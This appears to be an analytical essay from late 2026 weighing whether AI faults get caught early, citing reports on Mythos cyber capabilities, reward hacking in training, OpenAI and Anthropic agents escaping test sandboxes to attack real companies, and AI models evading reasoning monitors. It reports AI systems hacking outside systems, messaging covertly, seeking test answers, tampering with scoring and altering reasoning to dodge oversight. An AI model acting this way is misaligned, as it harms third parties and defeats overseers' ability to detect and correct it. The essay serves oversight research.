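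Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and a correct prediction of it could not be checked afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no validated method produces such probabilities, so governments should not rely on them, especially for costly restrictions. This is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate, whether it is 0.12% or 20%. Governments must still decide what to do, and they would also need to justify ignoring the danger.

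In September 2026 FRI launched a system in which AI models forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the models put the chance of AI causing the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 at under 5%. He suggests that the smaller disasters, which people can count, may be informative about the larger ones. This is reasonable if both have similar causes, such as software faults or criminal misuse. Smaller disasters would be much less informative about an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control.

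## What deployed AI systems have shown so far

Companies disclosed several smaller AI failures in 2026, so people can check how developers noticed them and whether the fixes worked. Constructive optimists predict that faults will become apparent while the damage is still limited, and that developers will then fix them. If this is right, developers should catch faults sooner with each generation of models, and old faults should become rarer.

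Critics such as Yudkowsky also expect early failures to be limited, because early systems are too weak to cause greater harm. Both sides therefore expected people to survive the failures of 2026, so their survival is not evidence for either side. The critics differ in predicting that faults will become harder to see as models improve, because a more capable model can do more without leaving signs of it.

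### A head start for defenders

One measured benefit of AI in daily use is the drop in injuries that Crawford cites for Waymo's self-driving cars. Another is in software security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because it was so good at hacking. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Anthropic gave access to a small group including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase so they could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers learned of them. This programme, Project Glasswing, is close to defensive acceleration in practice, although a single company decided who the defenders were.

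In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a step up from its predecessors. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, combining about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

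Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models of this class had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

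Repairing a flaw makes the public safer whichever model found it, so the increase is a benefit. It is weaker evidence that early access to the best model caused it.

The head start was also short. AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, less than six months after the Mythos announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that this model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

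Protection against misuse has improved too. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

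### A fault found in training

The best documented repair concerns reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing the task properly. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, during training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. The staff discarded three days of training, changed the exercises that had produced these habits and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

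An optimist would predict this, since the symptom was visible and the repair took only a few days. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes how the company's checks fell behind. By spring it was creating training exercises faster than it could vet them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which developers try to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April Anthropic froze changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some faulty exercises still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed warnings as false alarms.

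To see what such faults can cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with how it was scored. Neither the same model before that training nor several models Anthropic had released behaved nearly as badly. The experiment is good evidence that repairing the exercises matters. It also means that faults the reviewers miss could matter a great deal, and Anthropic suspects that some of them contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer.

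### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without the full safeguards of the versions its customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to go online and leave messages for one another, and some searched Hugging Face for the test answers. A few agents wrote that this was wrong and refused to take part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

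OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. The first message dates from 12 May. One internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but the managers who dealt with later problems did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents were soon communicating again after the tests restarted.

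Gold (2026) reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew the source, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found the activity through its own monitoring on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

OpenAI then paused some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to such tests. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also found that the model could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incident is therefore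 poor evidence of how often ordinary users' AI systems will do such things, though it shows what the underlying models can do.

The new defences failed within weeks. In September another OpenAI model in training reached the internet and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. OpenAI abandoned the model and paused training with tools for its most capable systems. This was its second pause (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). An optimist can point out that OpenAI reacted much faster than in July and that the known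 damage was trivial, but a critic can answer that the same type of failure recurred despite a determined effort to prevent it.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

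In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. It first described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than a failure of alignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had trusted the models' statements too much. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

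This revision supports the critics' case more than the break-ins do. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of a problem this serious, and the company initially mistook the problem for a milder one when it found it. The newer models' better behavior supports the optimists. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

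OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, which carries a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales. So far the companies have largely decided what to look for and what to publish. An outside investigation could check whether they missed or left out anything important.

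### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both, and tries to stop it before it does harm. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that this kind of oversight would probably become less effective unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked the question in its tests of new models. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This strengthens the critics' case because AISI made the prediction before it had the results.

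The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are of little use if the model no longer needs to write it down.

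AISI also instructed models to try to escape simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI has no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

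GPT-6 Astra's test results show why apparent safety gains are harder to interpret when monitoring is weaker. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged about half as many serious cases of misalignment for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when researchers told Astra to alter its written reasoning in some way, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

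Suppose monitors catch 80 of the 100 serious faults an older model commits, but only 40 faults in a newer model. The newer model may have committed only 50 faults, with the monitors working as well as before, or it may have committed 100 again, with the monitors missing 60.

AISI's simulations are a reason not to assume the better explanation. Researchers asked each model to complete a security exercise and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra carried out a full attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) stresses that all the actions were simulated and that the safeguards designed to block them were off. Attacks became much rarer when researchers told Astra that anything they had not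 listed was out of bounds. A developer can easily add that instruction, but only after noticing that the model needs it.

### Whether developers catch faults sooner

The most informative trend would be the time between the start of a fault and its discovery, compared across generations of models. If this time shrinks as models improve, the optimists' account of repair is holding up. If it grows, developers will be correcting their mistakes later just as the mistakes become more dangerous. The known incidents seem to favour the optimists:

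| Incident | Began | How long until the developer recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | About seven months |
| The earliest case in Anthropic's July disclosure | April 2026 | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents communicate and later enter Hugging Face | May 2026 | 68 days |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | September 2026 | Three minutes from the alert to a reviewer's response, and over two hours to stop the run |

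But the table exaggerates the improvement. A September incident that takes seven months to find won't be known until April 2027, so a list made in December can include only the recent incidents that developers found quickly. Anthropic might not have found its cases even by August if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted it to look. The September figures also start from the alert, so they leave out any time between the incident and the alert.

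Testers can avoid this problem by having models misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitors notice. AISI's escape test works this way, and its results show that detection has become worse. But the test used only one type of monitor, and companies can combine several. In Anthropic's own tests, its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. OpenAI also reports good results from its monitors. But both companies already knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitor, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch faults that nobody has seen before.

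Developers therefore seem to be getting faster at catching familiar faults, while unfamiliar faults seem to be getting harder to detect. The faster detection is the result of deliberate effort, as a constructive optimist would expect, and more effort might make unfamiliar faults easier to detect too. Some of that effort would have to go into methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI is already investigating such methods.

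Even a clear improvement would be limited evidence about superintelligence. The agents at OpenAI left messages that people could read, and they crashed a system their overseers depended on. A system more capable than its overseers might avoid both mistakes. A good record with weaker systems would show that developers are competent, but it would not refute Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical attempt.

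The next evidence may also be harder for outsiders to obtain. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders told the British prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that present safeguards would control more powerful systems. In August Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI systems produce more research than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI's leaders admitted that they did not know when or how much AI development would speed up. Outsiders could follow the trend more easily if companies published when each incident began, when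 somebody noticed it, and whether that person worked for the company.
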